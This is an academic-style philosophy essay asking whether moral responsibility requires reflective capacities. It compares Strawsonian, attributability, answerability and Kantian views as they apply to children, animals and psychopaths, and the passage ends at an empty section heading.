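# Does Moral Responsibility Require Understanding Justifications? Reflective and Non-Reflective Agents

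## Moral responsibility, the reactive attitudes and the capacities in dispute

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and their conduct that makes it proper to praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, philosophers generally take ordinary adults to have the powers this relation requires, and very young children and animals to lack them. They agree much less about what those powers are. Some hold that an agent must understand moral reasons, be able to question whether its motives are good, or be able to exchange justifications with other people. Others require less, such as that the agent acted from malice or kindness, or that blaming it does some good. The disagreement matters most for non-reflective agents, which act on intentions and may respond to reasons, but cannot assess their motives or exchange justifications,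 or can do so only in part.

A person whose hand is bitten will respond differently depending on who bit her, even if the wound is the same. If an adult bites her during an argument, she will probably resent the adult and expect an apology. If a four-year-old bites her because someone has taken away his toy, she may scold him, but mostly to teach him, and she would think it odd to bear him a grudge a week later. If a dog bites her when she reaches for its bone, she might shout at it and then blame its owner or herself. If a psychopath (roughly, a person with little guilt or concern for others, who may reason perfectly well) bites her because it amuses him, she is likely to be torn. He meant it, which makes resentment natural, but if something is missing in him, resentment may have no more point than it has with the dog.

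### Causing, being liable and being to blame

All four biters are causally responsible for the wound, which means only that they caused it. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, points out that weather systems can be responsible for a humid summer in the same sense. His main example is a guest who knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is causally responsible whether or not he meant to do it. If he did it on purpose, a court might also order him to pay, which makes him legally responsible, and the host and the other guests might judge that he deserves their anger, which makes him morally responsible.

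Legal and moral responsibility often coincide, but the law has purposes of its own, and it can make a dog's owner pay for a bite that the owner neither wanted nor saw. *Moral responsibility in psychopathy* (2017), an article for psychiatrists, contrasts an "exempting view", on which psychopaths cannot function as moral agents, with a "mitigating view", on which their impairments only reduce their responsibility. Clinicians and courts are typically more comfortable with mitigation, but their preference does not settle whether psychopaths are morally responsible.

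Judging an act also differs from judging an agent. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She has done something terrible, but she may not be to blame if she had no reason to expect it. She is still a responsible adult, with a good defence. The doubt about the four-year-old is whether he is the kind of agent who can be to blame for such things at all.

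### Strawson's account

Most of the current debate stems from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture that P. F. Strawson gave to the British Academy (Strawson, 1962). The lecture addresses determinism, the thesis that past events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including human choices. "Optimists" thought that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. "Pessimists" replied that blame is justified only if a person deserves it, and that deserving it requires a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought that the optimists had left out the vital role of ordinary human feeling, and that the pessimists had mistakenly turned to metaphysics to supply what was missing.

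So he started with the feelings of people who deal with one another directly, such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt. If someone treads on his hand by accident while trying to help him, the pain may be as sharp as if the person had done it out of contempt or malice, but the accident does not provoke the same kind and degree of resentment. Similarly, a person who receives a benefit has reason to be grateful if someone meant to confer it out of good will, but not if it was an unintended by-product of some other plan.

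These feelings, which philosophers call reactive attitudes, respond to the good will, ill will or indifference towards others that a person's action expresses. A victim may resent an indifferent bystander who watches the dog bite and goes on eating his lunch, even though he wished nobody harm. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, reports a definition by the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, on which a reactive attitude is x's reaction to x's perception of, or belief about, the quality of y's will towards z. In resentment x and z are the same person, since the victim reacts to how someone treated her. In indignation all three differ, as when a neighbour is angry on the victim's behalf. In guilt x and y are the same person, since a wrongdoer reacts to his own ill will. The definition allows x to be mistaken about y's will, which matters a good deal with animals.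 For example, a visitor who mistakes a frightened dog for a spiteful one will be angry at ill will that the dog does not have.

Strawson thinks the reactive attitudes reflect a demand that people show one another a certain degree of good will or regard, or at least no ill will or callous disregard. People make this demand on behalf of others as well as themselves. In his words, "The making of the demand is the proneness to such attitudes." Being prone to resent a bite, for example, is the same thing as demanding that others not bite. On this view, people do not first adopt a rule and then enforce it with their feelings.

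Philosophers disagree about how wide the class of reactive attitudes should be. R. Jay Wallace, a prominent follower of Strawson, restricts it to resentment, indignation and guilt because he thinks these have the right connection to holding someone to an expectation. Russell (2013) objects in *Responsibility, Naturalism, and "The Morality System"* that this makes responsibility wholly negative and leaves out gratitude and admiration. The choice matters for non-reflective agents. Strawson's list includes gratitude, so if a dog pulls a child out of a river, the parents' gratitude might be a sign that they see the dog as in some way responsible, which it could not be on Wallace's list.

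### Excuses and exemptions

Strawson next sorts the pleas that can make people give up their resentment into two groups. The first group, excuses, includes "He didn't know", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". These pleas show that a normal agent did not act with ill will. For example, an actor who bites a real hand, believing it to be rubber, hurts someone without showing any disregard for them. The demand for regard still applies to him, and he has met it.

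"He's only a child" works differently. It invites the victim to stop seeing the child as someone from whom she can demand adult regard, without denying that he bit in anger and meant to hurt. Pleas of this sort are exemptions. The two labels come from a later essay by the philosopher Gary Watson. Strawson's examples also include people with severe mental illness or compulsive behaviour and, in the language of 1962, the "moral idiot". He also mentions temporary conditions, such as great strain or hypnotic suggestion, but quickly sets them aside.

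When we exempt someone from the reactive attitudes, we move from the participant stance to the objective stance. In the participant stance, we treat another person as a party to a relationship, someone to resent, thank, forgive or argue with. In the objective stance, we treat them as someone to manage, cure, train or perhaps just avoid. Strawson writes that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The objective stance allows emotions such as fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude.

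This division needs two qualifications. First, anyone can take the objective stance towards a normal adult for a while, as a rest from the strains of involvement, for reasons of policy or out of curiosity. A doctor who views the adult biter as a case to handle has not shown that the biter is exempt. Second, as Strawson says, parents cannot take either stance towards a young child in its pure form. Their treatment of the child is a compromise that keeps shifting away from the objective stance, and "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". A mother who tells her son that he has been unkind is partly training him and already partly reproaching him. So exemption can come in degrees, and a four-year-old may be exempt from much, but not all, of what people demand of adults.

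### What Strawson leaves unexplained

Strawson exempts these agents because they lack, in some or all respects, the capacity for ordinary adult relationships. He only hints at what takes that capacity away. A person may live in a world of delusion, behave in ways that make sense only in terms of unconscious purposes, or have no moral sense, which for Strawson means being impervious to guilt, remorse and the feeling of obligation. These are quite different defects, since a deluded person may feel terrible guilt and a psychopath may see the world accurately. Strawson explains the child's case only by calling the child "morally undeveloped".

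Strawson's brevity suits his purpose. He wanted to show that people never exempt someone because they believe determinism is true of that person, and for that he needed only familiar grounds of exemption that have nothing to do with determinism. Deciding whether a particular child or animal belongs on the list requires a much fuller account of those grounds.

Watson (2012), in *La responsabilité et les limites du mal*, the French version of his 1987 essay, shows that quality of will alone cannot explain why some agents are exempt. A child can be malicious, a psychotic person hostile and a sociopath indifferent, and people exempt them anyway. Watson also sees that this is dangerous for Strawson, because his rivals will offer their own explanations. The pessimist will say that determinism is what exempts, and the optimist that exempt agents are those on whom the moral demand has no useful effect.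 Watson suggests that exemptions mark the limits of whom one can intelligibly address with such a demand.

Hieronymi's reconstruction offers a different repair. As Heyndels presents it, a society fits its demands to the capacities its members ordinarily have. If everybody had the self-control, attention and memory of someone fairly drunk, people would expect less of one another, and what now counts as disregard might pass as normal behaviour. Exempt agents are then outliers whom the usual demands fit poorly. This explains why not everyone could be exempt, since not everyone can be an outlier. It helps less with the case of the bitten hand. An exceptionally cruel man is also unusual, but nobody thinks this exempts him. What exempts someone has to be an unusual lack of some relevant capacity, and the dispute is about which capacities are relevant.

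Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, makes the related objection that Strawson gives no account of the moral capacity that separates responsible agents from the rest. Without one, nobody can criticise the practice of holding people responsible. If a community holds juveniles or mentally incompetent people responsible, that does not show that they are. For this reason, Tognazzini reports, most philosophers who follow Strawson now say that a responsible agent is an *appropriate* target of the reactive attitudes, not merely someone whom others in fact resent or thank. The amendment seems right, but the view now depends entirely on what makes a target appropriate.

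Animals are the hardest case to place in Strawson's account because he writes throughout about human beings. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) observes that their exemption is inferred from his list of exempt groups. The standard justification is that these groups cannot take part in interpersonal relationships, but many dog owners would dispute that this is true of dogs. Strawson also leaves open whether anger at a dog is a reactive attitude. When the philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to define the term more precisely, Strawson replied that it did not seem to matter if "reactive" had no strict definition, and he never explained why the reactive and objective attitudes should conflict.

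### Four capacities under one name

A common explanation for why some agents are exempt from moral responsibility is that they cannot understand moral reasons or justifications. But "understanding a justification" can mean at least four things, and an argument that works for one meaning may fail for another.

The least demanding capacity is responding to a reason, which means being moved by what makes an act good or bad, such as another's distress, without necessarily thinking of it as a reason. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert 2025) opens with a 1964 experiment in which Stanley Wechkin, Jules Masserman and William Terris gave rhesus monkeys a device that delivered food to the monkey that used it and a painful shock to another monkey. Most of the monkeys held back from the food. One went without eating for five days and another for twelve. If the other monkey's suffering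 stopped them, they responded to a reason, and they could have done so without thinking that suffering counts against an act. The behaviour alone does not prove that the suffering stopped them, since a monkey that merely found the screams unpleasant might also have left the device alone.

Recognising a reason means grasping that a consideration counts for or against an act. Russell imagines a woman, Jill, who cannot feel fear but can identify dangerous situations, discuss them intelligently and predict how other people will react. His character Jack similarly knows the moral norms, can follow them and foresees what will happen if he does not, but feels nothing when they are violated. He seems to recognise reasons without being moved by them, the reverse of the monkeys' case on its most generous reading. Philosophers disagree about how separate the two capacities are. Russell thinks Jack's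 lack of feeling weakens both his motivation and his sensitivity to moral considerations, so his grasp of those considerations stays superficial. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility is among the most influential, require a responsible agent to recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, but only to have been guided by them on occasion.

Another capacity is assessing one's own motives, which means stepping back from an inclination and asking whether to act on it. Suppose the four-year-old can say, when asked, that biting is bad because it hurts. He recognises a reason not to bite. But when the toy disappears he gets angry, and it does not occur to him to ask whether his own anger is a good reason to bite. This capacity is different from self-control, though the two are easily confused. A dog that has learned to leave food on the floor restrains itself without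 assessing its motives, and a smoker can judge his craving a bad reason to smoke and still light up.

Exchanging justifications means giving others reasons for what one did, and understanding and answering theirs. It requires language or an equivalent, and some idea of what another person would accept. An adult whom a stroke has left unable to produce or follow sentences might still notice that she is about to lash out at a nurse, think better of it and stop. She would be assessing her motives without being able to exchange justifications. The capacities also do not form a strict sequence, because a child will protest "he started it", a crude justification, well before he examines his own motives with any care.

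### Patients, subjects and agents

Writers on animals call a being that is owed moral concern a moral patient, and a being that can be morally responsible a moral agent. Most adults are both. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the philosopher Tom Regan used "moral patient" more narrowly, for beings that are patients but not agents, such as young children and animals. He argued that these beings cannot control their behaviour in the way that accountability requires, and cannot apply moral principles in deciding what to do. He concluded that they "cannot do what is right, nor can they do what is wrong".

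Regan accepted that moral patients can do harm, as when a dog badly hurts a visitor, but he claimed that the harm is not a wrong, any more than the harm done by a falling branch is. This position appeals to defenders of animal rights because it lets animals have rights without having duties. But it conflates the judgment that an agent is not accountable for an act with the judgment that the act was neither right nor wrong. The second judgment needs its own argument. Simoneau-Gilbert resists Regan's view by separating moral agency from moral responsibility and treating agency as a matter of degree. The philosopher Mark Rowlands instead adds a category between Regan's two, the moral subject, which can be moved by moral reasons whether or not it is responsible for what it does. The hungry monkeys would be moral subjects if they held back because of another's pain.

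The word "responsible" also has different senses. Attributability means that an action reflects the agent's character or values, and so reflects well or badly on the agent. Answerability means that others can ask the agent for the reasons behind an action or attitude. Accountability means that others may make demands of the agent and blame it for failing to meet them. These may not all require the same capacities. For example, the four-year-old's bite might show real spite even if no one could sensibly ask him to justify it.

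## Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers came to separate attributability from accountability by arguing about adults, in an exchange between Susan Wolf and Gary Watson in the 1990s.

### Wolf's charge and Watson's reply

In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), Wolf criticised "real self" views of responsibility, which Watson and Harry Frankfurt had defended in the 1970s. On these views, a person is responsible for an act that comes from her real self, roughly one done from a desire that she endorses or that fits her values. A hypnotised man who bites someone is therefore not responsible, because the bite has nothing to do with what he values, but a bully who bites because he thinks weak people deserve to be hurt is responsible.

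Wolf thought this kind of responsibility was superficial. As Shoemaker (2020) recounts in *Responsibility: The State of the Question*, she compared it to criticising a car's bent axle for the noise the car makes. The axle causes the noise, but nobody blames it the way they blame people. The bully's values might be like the axle if he got them from a brutal upbringing, as Wolf's character JoJo did. JoJo is a dictator's son who grows up to share his father's cruelty. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf writes that blame judges the person "in some more focused, noninstrumental, and seemingly more serious way". She concluded that such blame requires the person to be able to form their values in the light of what is true and good.

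Replying in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Watson agreed that responsibility involves more than tracing acts to a person's values, but he denied that tracing them is superficial. Unlike an axle, a person has values, and they are a large part of who she is. An act that discloses them therefore discloses her, and it is hard to see how an appraisal could go much deeper. Watson called this "aretaic" appraisal, from the Greek word for excellence. It includes judging someone kind, brave, selfish or cowardly, and the responsibility that goes with it is attributability.

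Carlsson, in *Shame and Attributability*, discusses Watson's example of a colleague who fails to return a book. Someone might call this shoddy, and Watson counts the remark as a kind of blame, even if the speaker does not think the colleague deserves any unpleasant treatment. This kind of blame, aretaic appraisal, does not require a victim. A woman who gives up her ideals for a dull but secure job may have acted like a coward without wronging anybody.

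Accountability begins when the owner of the book demands it back and holds the failure to return it against the colleague. Watson thinks fairness matters only at this point. A judgment about someone's character can be accurate or inaccurate, but it requires nothing of her. A demand exposes her to adverse treatment if she fails to meet it, so it makes sense to ask whether she had a reasonable chance of meeting it. Someone whose squalid childhood made it overwhelmingly difficult to learn respect for others may still be cruel, but it may be unfair to hold her to the usual standard. Watson can therefore accept much of what Wolf says about JoJo while insisting that JoJo's cruelty is really his.

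Adverse treatment less clearly explains why fairness matters to one kind of responsibility and not the other. Carlsson points out that people often resent someone privately, or resent the dead, and that this need not hurt the person they blame. He also imagines a bully who competes with his gang to humiliate a victim and is proud when the victim resents him. Carlsson thinks guilt explains the difference, because it always hurts the person who feels it, so a wrongdoer has to deserve it. Shame, which he takes to be the form of self-blame that belongs to attributability, hurts too, but he holds that it only has to be fitting, meaning that it responds accurately to one's character.

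If Carlsson is right, it is harder to say that blaming a dog is unfair. Shouting at the dog may be unfair because it frightens him, but private resentment does him no harm. And if he cannot feel guilt, he cannot suffer in the way that matters most on Carlsson's account. Whatever is wrong with resenting a dog probably has to do with what the dog is like, not with how the resentment affects him.

### Why Watson leaves animals out

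Watson denies that attributability extends to animals, even though it depends on what an act shows about its agent and people often call dogs loyal, greedy or vicious. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) quotes Watson's 1996 essay, which says that aretaic appraisal concerns "one's purposes, ends, choices, concerns, cares, attachments, and commitments" and presupposes "the capacity for adopting and pursuing ends". A dog that guards a bone is pursuing something, but Watson seems to doubt that it has adopted an end, in the sense of taking something to be worth pursuing rather than just wanting it. If the dog has no view of what is worth pursuing, its bite cannot express one, and so is not attributable to the dog in Watson's sense.

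Fischer and Tognazzini (2011), in *The Physiognomy of Responsibility*, agree with Watson about dogs. They think that whether an agent is a "sensible target" of aretaic appraisal depends on whether the agent exercised the capacities that make such appraisal appropriate. On their view, a vicious dog is not morally vicious, because it cannot intend to hurt anyone or show a lack of moral concern. They contrast the dog with certain psychopaths, who can have specifically moral intentions.

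Both exclusions are open to doubt. Watson's list includes cares and attachments, and it is not obvious that anyone adopts those. A dog that waits at the door for weeks for its dead owner seems attached to her in a fairly ordinary sense. If attachments are enough for appraisal, the dog should qualify. Restricting appraisal to adopted ends should also exclude a good deal of human affection. Delon challenges Fischer and Tognazzini by citing evidence that chimpanzees, orcas and bottlenose dolphins sometimes hurt each other intentionally. He also finds it odd to appraise a psychopath, who grasps moral reasons but does not respond to them, while refusing to appraise an animal that does respond to them.

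Fischer and Tognazzini could answer that the psychopath's indifference is a stance because he understands what he is ignoring. An orca, by contrast, may intend to hurt a dolphin without any idea that hurting it should be a concern. But this answer makes recognising reasons a condition of attributability, a stronger requirement than the word "character" suggests.

### Shoemaker's three kinds

Watson's two kinds of responsibility are nested, because an act for which someone is accountable must also be attributable to her. Shoemaker argued for three distinct kinds in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) and worked them out in detail in his book *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015). He starts from people's mixed feelings about those with dementia, depression, psychopathy or mild intellectual disabilities, who seem open to some of the usual responses but not to others.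 Strawson's followers mostly rely on a single notion of quality of will, which makes this ambivalence hard to explain. Shoemaker therefore divides quality of will into quality of character, quality of judgment and quality of regard.

Suppose a man bites a stranger in a quarrel over a parking space. The bite may show that he is a brute, and witnesses may feel disdain for him. This is attributability, which concerns character. It requires only that he has cares (emotional dispositions) or commitments (views about what is worthwhile) for the bite to express. Witnesses may also disapprove of the bite because it is a stupid way to settle a quarrel. This is answerability, which concerns judgment. It requires an ability to weigh reasons, so that one can ask the man why he bit the stranger instead of walking away. If he could not have seen any reason to walk away, he did not choose biting over walking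 away in the relevant sense, and could not properly regret his choice. The stranger, in turn, may be angry that the man treated him as though his pain did not matter. This is accountability, which concerns regard for others and requires empathy. In Shoemaker's sense, empathy can mean seeing another person's perspective as a source of reasons, or simply feeling what that person feels.

Shoemaker thinks an agent can be responsible in any of these ways without being responsible in the others. Talbert (2016) collects several of his examples in a review of *Responsibility from the Margins*. Someone who hurts another person on a whim may show a lack of regard without revealing anything about her character. A person with autism may weigh reasons well but have difficulty with empathy, and an adult with a mild intellectual disability may judge poorly but be able to feel what she has done to somebody.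 Disdain may be a fitting response to a psychopath even though anger is not.

The three kinds of responsibility are hard to keep apart in the case of the psychopath. Talbert observes that when we call someone cruel, we normally disapprove of him, partly because of the judgments he tends to make. On Shoemaker's theory, it is fitting to disdain the psychopath's cruelty but not to disapprove of his judgment that other people's interests do not count. Talbert suspects that Shoemaker would not mind much if people used "disapproval" here, since Shoemaker is interested in an emotion that responds specifically to agents who can weigh reasons, whatever it is called.

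Animals and very young children may lack characters in Shoemaker's sense, which would exclude them even from attributability. But it is hard to see why all of them would lack characters. Shoemaker insists that some cares involve no evaluation, and a dog's ten-year devotion to one person seems as clear a case of an emotional disposition as any. Human cares may differ from canine ones, but the difference cannot be that human cares rest on judgments.

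Gorman, in *The Minimal Approval Account of Attributability*, offers a condition between Shoemaker's and a full requirement of reflection. On this account, an act is attributable to an agent only if the mental process behind it disposes her to approve at least minimally, on reflection, of being moved by the motive she acted on. The agent does not have to actually reflect. But it is hard to say what a dog would approve of on reflection without imagining a dog with a very different capacity for reflection.

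### Attributability without answerability

The argument for separating attributability from answerability rests on cases in which something reflects on a person although she could not justify it. In one of Shoemaker's cases, a man fears spiders but sincerely believes that they are harmless. He can try to answer for the fear and for the belief, but there is no reason for which he holds both, so he cannot justify the combination. Yet people criticise him for being irrational.

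His other cases involve love. The mother of a serial killer thinks her son is worthless, but she cannot stop caring about him. A woman still cares about a former partner who treated her horribly. Shoemaker thinks these attachments reveal a great deal about who the women are but do not rest on reasons. Demanding that the women justify them would be pointless, because a demand is a form of communication and they have no reasons to offer in reply.

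In a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for something if it is rationally connected to her judgments about what is worthwhile or what counts as a reason. People are therefore not responsible for their height or heartbeat, and it would make no sense to ask them to justify either. They can be responsible for fears, desires and failures to notice things, as well as for deliberate choices, because all of these can reflect their judgments, including judgments they have never put into words and might reject if they did.

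Smith thinks the man who fears spiders is responsible for his irrationality simply because he is responsible for the two attitudes that make it up. Similarly, if a woman is responsible for her contempt for people of another race and for refusing to hire them, it makes little sense to ask whether she is also responsible for her racism. Smith admits that the cases are not quite parallel, because contempt is objectionable in itself, while the fear and the belief may each be unobjectionable on their own. She tentatively answers that either the fear or the belief must be mistaken, even if nobody knows which.

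Smith is also not convinced that the mother's care is independent of reasons. A woman who gave her baby up for adoption at birth and had no contact with him afterwards would probably not feel it. So the care seems to respond to a shared history, which the mother could cite if someone asked. But a history can explain why someone cares without being her reason for caring, and Smith concedes that she cannot settle the matter with examples.

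Smith mainly argues that attributability without answerability would not be responsibility. If a trait is attributable to a person whenever it explains her conduct, then obsessive-compulsive disorder should count as attributable, since it affects what she wants and how others deal with her. But people do not call a woman a coward when the disorder makes her too afraid of contamination to leave home. If they criticise a man for failing to visit a friend in hospital and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder, they withdraw the criticism. Smith infers that when people use words like "coward", they presuppose that the person can answer for what the words describe.

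This is a good objection to the 2011 version of the theory, but less so to the 2015 version. Talbert reports that in his book Shoemaker excludes behaviour that is merely compulsive and does not reflect the agent's cares and commitments. That would explain, without appealing to answerability, why we withdraw the word "coward". The same case is difficult for Smith, since a woman who fears contamination appears to judge that the world outside is dangerous. Smith acknowledges that this is a serious concern. She expects to show that such disorders lack the right kind of connection between judgment and attitude, but she does not do so in the paper.

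### One continuum or two kinds of blame

Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability with two stories about a married couple. In the first, Martha hints every year at what she would like for their anniversary, and George always gives her carnations, her least favourite flower. She is disappointed and eventually gives up. In the second, she swings a golf club at him after discovering that he has had several affairs. Shoemaker thinks she holds George answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

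Smith thinks the only difference is how badly George has behaved. She imagines Martha losing her temper over the carnations and telling George, with obvious resentment, that she doesn't like them. On Shoemaker's description, Martha would now be holding George accountable, though nothing about him or his conduct has changed. Smith places disappointment, resentment and reproach on a single continuum, and thinks how far along it a blamer should go depends on the seriousness of the offence, the relationship and perhaps the blamer's own record.

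Smith is right that Martha's reaction cannot determine what kind of responsibility George has. But George can presumably both weigh reasons and feel for his wife, so his case cannot show whether the two abilities support different kinds of responsibility. A better test is someone who has one ability without the other, such as the adult who judges poorly but can feel another person's hurt. Smith's unified view is less attractive here, because Smith would have to say either that this adult is not really responsible to the extent that they cannot judge, or that feeling the hurt already involves a judgment about reasons.

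### Being answerable without having an answer

Hubbs (2013), in *Answerability without Answers*, defends Smith's position against the case of the mother. He calls the position "rationalist" because it bases responsibility on the reasons for which a person can answer. He draws on Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that someone can accept the question "Why did you do that?" without being able to answer it. A petty thief who says "I just felt like it" offers no justification, but he still accepts the question, whereas he might reject it if he had taken the thing by mistake. A sneeze differs from the theft because the sneezer does not sneeze because she sees some good in it, even though one can explain what sneezing is good for.

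Hubbs argues that people who ask "Why?" are sometimes demanding that the other person either defend what she did or disavow it, rather than asking for information. The thief can disavow his theft by admitting that it was wrong, even though he cannot undo it. Likewise, the mother can admit that she should not care about her son, even though she cannot reason herself out of caring. In doing so, she treats her care as something that calls for reasons, and Hubbs concludes that she is answerable for it after all. Objecting that she cannot control her care would miss the point, since the rationalists deny that responsibility requires such control.

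This works well for a mother who thinks her love is a mistake, but less well for one who thinks her son is a terrible person and that loving one's child requires no justification. The second mother does not disavow anything, because she thinks it is out of place to ask what justifies her love. Hubbs could say she is wrong, but he would then need an argument that does not depend on her accepting the question.

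Hubbs makes answerability less demanding, but his version still excludes animals. His paper begins with a puppy that destroys a couch. The owner may be angry and may scold the puppy, but it makes no sense to demand that the puppy justify what it did. The puppy can neither accept nor answer the question "Why?", so it has no moral responsibility if answerability is the only kind.

### The three kinds and the four capacities

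The table below shows whether each of the three kinds of responsibility requires each of the four capacities that people might mean by "understanding a justification".

| Capacity | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a reason | No: cruelty reflects on an agent whom the victim's distress leaves cold | Yes, but the reasons need not be moral ones | Disputed: Shoemaker requires empathy, Smith nothing beyond answerability |
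| Recognising a reason | Disputed: Smith requires a judgment about reasons, Shoemaker accepts cares without one | Yes, but it is disputed whether the agent must be able to see the reasons against the act | Disputed: Shoemaker accepts feeling what the victim feels |
| Assessing one's own motives | Disputed: Gorman appeals to what the agent would approve of on reflection | Disputed: weighing alternatives may involve it, but Smith includes unreflective judgments | Disputed: Watson requires adopted ends, Shoemaker does not |
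| Exchanging justifications | Disputed: not for Watson, but Smith requires that a demand for reasons make sense | Disputed: Hubbs requires only that the agent can accept the question | Disputed: Wallace requires it, Shoemaker only a grasp of the demand for acknowledgment |

The trouble in the bottom row arises partly because "answerable" is ambiguous. In a later essay, Watson (2019) distinguishes first-personal answerability, which is implicit in attributability, from second-personal answerability, which is a kind of accountability. Presumably a hermit could ask himself why he lives as he does, even with nobody to demand an explanation. He would need to be able to assess his own motives, but not to exchange justifications with anyone.

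### What the distinction settles

The distinction between attributability and accountability strengthens the case against Regan, since an act can reflect badly on an agent whom nobody can hold to account. Anyone who wants to exempt non-reflective agents from all moral assessment would have to show either that attributability also requires an exchange of justifications or that attributability is impossible without accountability.

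Many philosophers resist attributability, though, and not only for Smith's reasons. Shoemaker describes two other common replies. Some say it is a kind of moral agency, not responsibility, so an agent can do good and bad things without being responsible for them. Others grant that it is a kind of responsibility but say they care only about accountability, because that is where harsh treatment requires a justification. Shoemaker finds the second reply baffling, since people sometimes reorganise their whole lives in response to what someone else is like. Luvisotto, in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, also defends attributability as genuine responsibility and denies that it reduces to accountability.

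Rudy-Hiller says in *It's (almost) all about desert* that the most basic of these disagreements is about the role deserved harm should play in a theory of responsibility. That seems plausible, and it means the distinction has shifted part of the original dispute to this question without resolving it. Two people can agree that a bite reflects badly on a dog and that nobody may make demands of him. If one of them thinks responsibility is about deserving harm, she will say the dog is not responsible. The other may say the dog is responsible in the way that matters when deciding whether to let him near a child.

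The choice of words can still have consequences. Shoemaker warns that people excluded from the responsibility community often also lose recognition, respect and emotional engagement, so it is morally harmful to treat someone as not responsible when he is responsible in some way. But that harm is not evidence that a particular agent is responsible in any way. Attributing the bite to the dog's character first requires deciding whether he cares about guarding food or merely does it out of habit.

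## The argument that moral action needs reflective self-government

Christine Korsgaard, a leading contemporary Kantian, thinks conduct is open to moral evaluation only if the agent can ask themselves whether they should act on what they feel. The dog cannot ask this, so on her view it would not matter morally whether he cares about guarding his food or does it out of habit. If she is right, her view supports Regan's claim that animals can do neither right nor wrong, however kind or vicious their behaviour looks.

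### Instinct and reason

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) adopts Kant's idea that every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is whatever makes it occur to the agent to act, such as seeing something as edible or dangerous. The principle determines what the agent does about it. If a cat's principle is to chase small scurrying creatures, a moving mouse gives it an incentive to run. If a woman's principle is to help people in need, seeing someone in trouble gives her an incentive to help.

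For Korsgaard, an animal's principles are its instincts, in a broad sense that includes what it has learned. A puppy that has encountered a porcupine and a beehive comes to see both as things to avoid. She calls this ability to learn "intelligence" and distinguishes it sharply from rationality, so a very clever animal could still be non-rational. She also thinks animals act rather than merely react. The smell of a pie can make someone salivate or walk to the kitchen, but only the walk is an action, because he has some grasp that it is an appropriate response. Korsgaard thinks animals have a primitive version of this grasp, an automatic sense that the situation calls for a certain response.

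On this view, animals cannot assess their own motives. A dog sees the hand near his bone as something to bite. A person whose food is being taken may also notice that she is angry, and that her anger makes her want to slap the thief. Korsgaard calls this being conscious of "the ground as a ground". It allows the person to ask whether the theft is a good reason for a slap. Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, quotes a later remark of Korsgaard's that an animal's attitudes are "a lens through which she sees the world", and so not among the things she sees.

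Kant gives the test for answering the question in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he says that people should act only on principles they could will as universal laws. The test applies to doing a certain act for a certain end, not just to whether the act would achieve that end. A man who wants to bite his opponent to win an argument has to ask whether he could will that everyone settle arguments this way. If he could not, he has in effect laid down a law against it for himself and everyone else, which is what Kant means when he says that rational beings have legislative wills.

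Kant concluded that human beings have no duties to animals, only duties to themselves regarding animals. Korsgaard disagrees, and she spends most of her lecture arguing that his own premises support obligations to animals. So she does not use animals' lack of moral agency to justify treating them badly.

### The argument step by step

Korsgaard's argument against animal morality can be reconstructed as follows:

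1. An animal acts because it perceives something as to be eaten, fled, fought and so on. It follows a principle, but it is not aware of the principle.
2. A reflective being is also aware that she is inclined to act, and of what inclines her.
3. Once she is aware of this, she has to ask whether it is a good reason, and endorse or reject the principle of acting on it.
4. Only a principle that an agent can endorse or reject in this way is one that she has adopted.
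5. Moral evaluation applies to the principles that agents have adopted.
6. Therefore, the conduct of an agent that cannot become aware of its own grounds for acting is not open to moral evaluation.

Korsgaard calls the capacity described in the second and third steps normative self-government. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she explains it as the capacity to be motivated by the thought that one ought to do something, and says that it belongs to the form of moral motivation rather than just its content. Experiments on animal altruism therefore do not worry her much. A monkey and a person might both go hungry to spare someone else pain, and their motives might have the same content, but only the person could do it because she thinks she ought to.

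The fifth step is the most doubtful. Korsgaard supports it by saying that animals have no moral obligations, because we cannot expect them to regulate their conduct by assessing principles they are not conscious of. That seems right, but an agent without obligations might still act well or badly. In a footnote, she acknowledges that David Hume's moral theory can make sense of praising animals for sympathy or maternal love, because it recognises "natural virtues" that do not depend on moral thought. She replies that even a follower of Hume would not blame an animal for being unprincipled or thoughtless, so at least some moral qualities require reflection. But this does not show that kindness and cruelty require it, and those are the qualities people usually have in mind when they praise or condemn an animal. People also admire some acts that the agent, on reflection, believed were wrong, as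 when Huckleberry Finn protects a runaway slave.

Nelson objects instead that Korsgaard uses "rationality" in two senses. On his reading, she argues that rationality is necessary and sufficient for morality, and that animals are not moral because they are not rational. But on her interpretation of Kant, people can view themselves from two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint, they explain behaviour by its causes, and rationality is another psychological process with causes. From the practical standpoint, they decide what to do and must regard themselves as free. Nelson argues that morality requires the freedom that belongs to the practical standpoint, but evidence that animals are not rational can only be theoretical. Therefore, no psychological finding could show that an animal lacks the rationality that morality requires.

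Korsgaard's argument probably survives this objection. To exclude animals, she needs rationality to be only necessary for morality, not sufficient. It is plausible that a being must be psychologically able to ask "What should I do?" before it can occupy the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. She admits that whether any animals can ask this is an empirical question. She believes the line between rational and non-rational beings falls between humans and other animals, but allows that some other species might turn out to be rational.

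### Moral emotions without reflection

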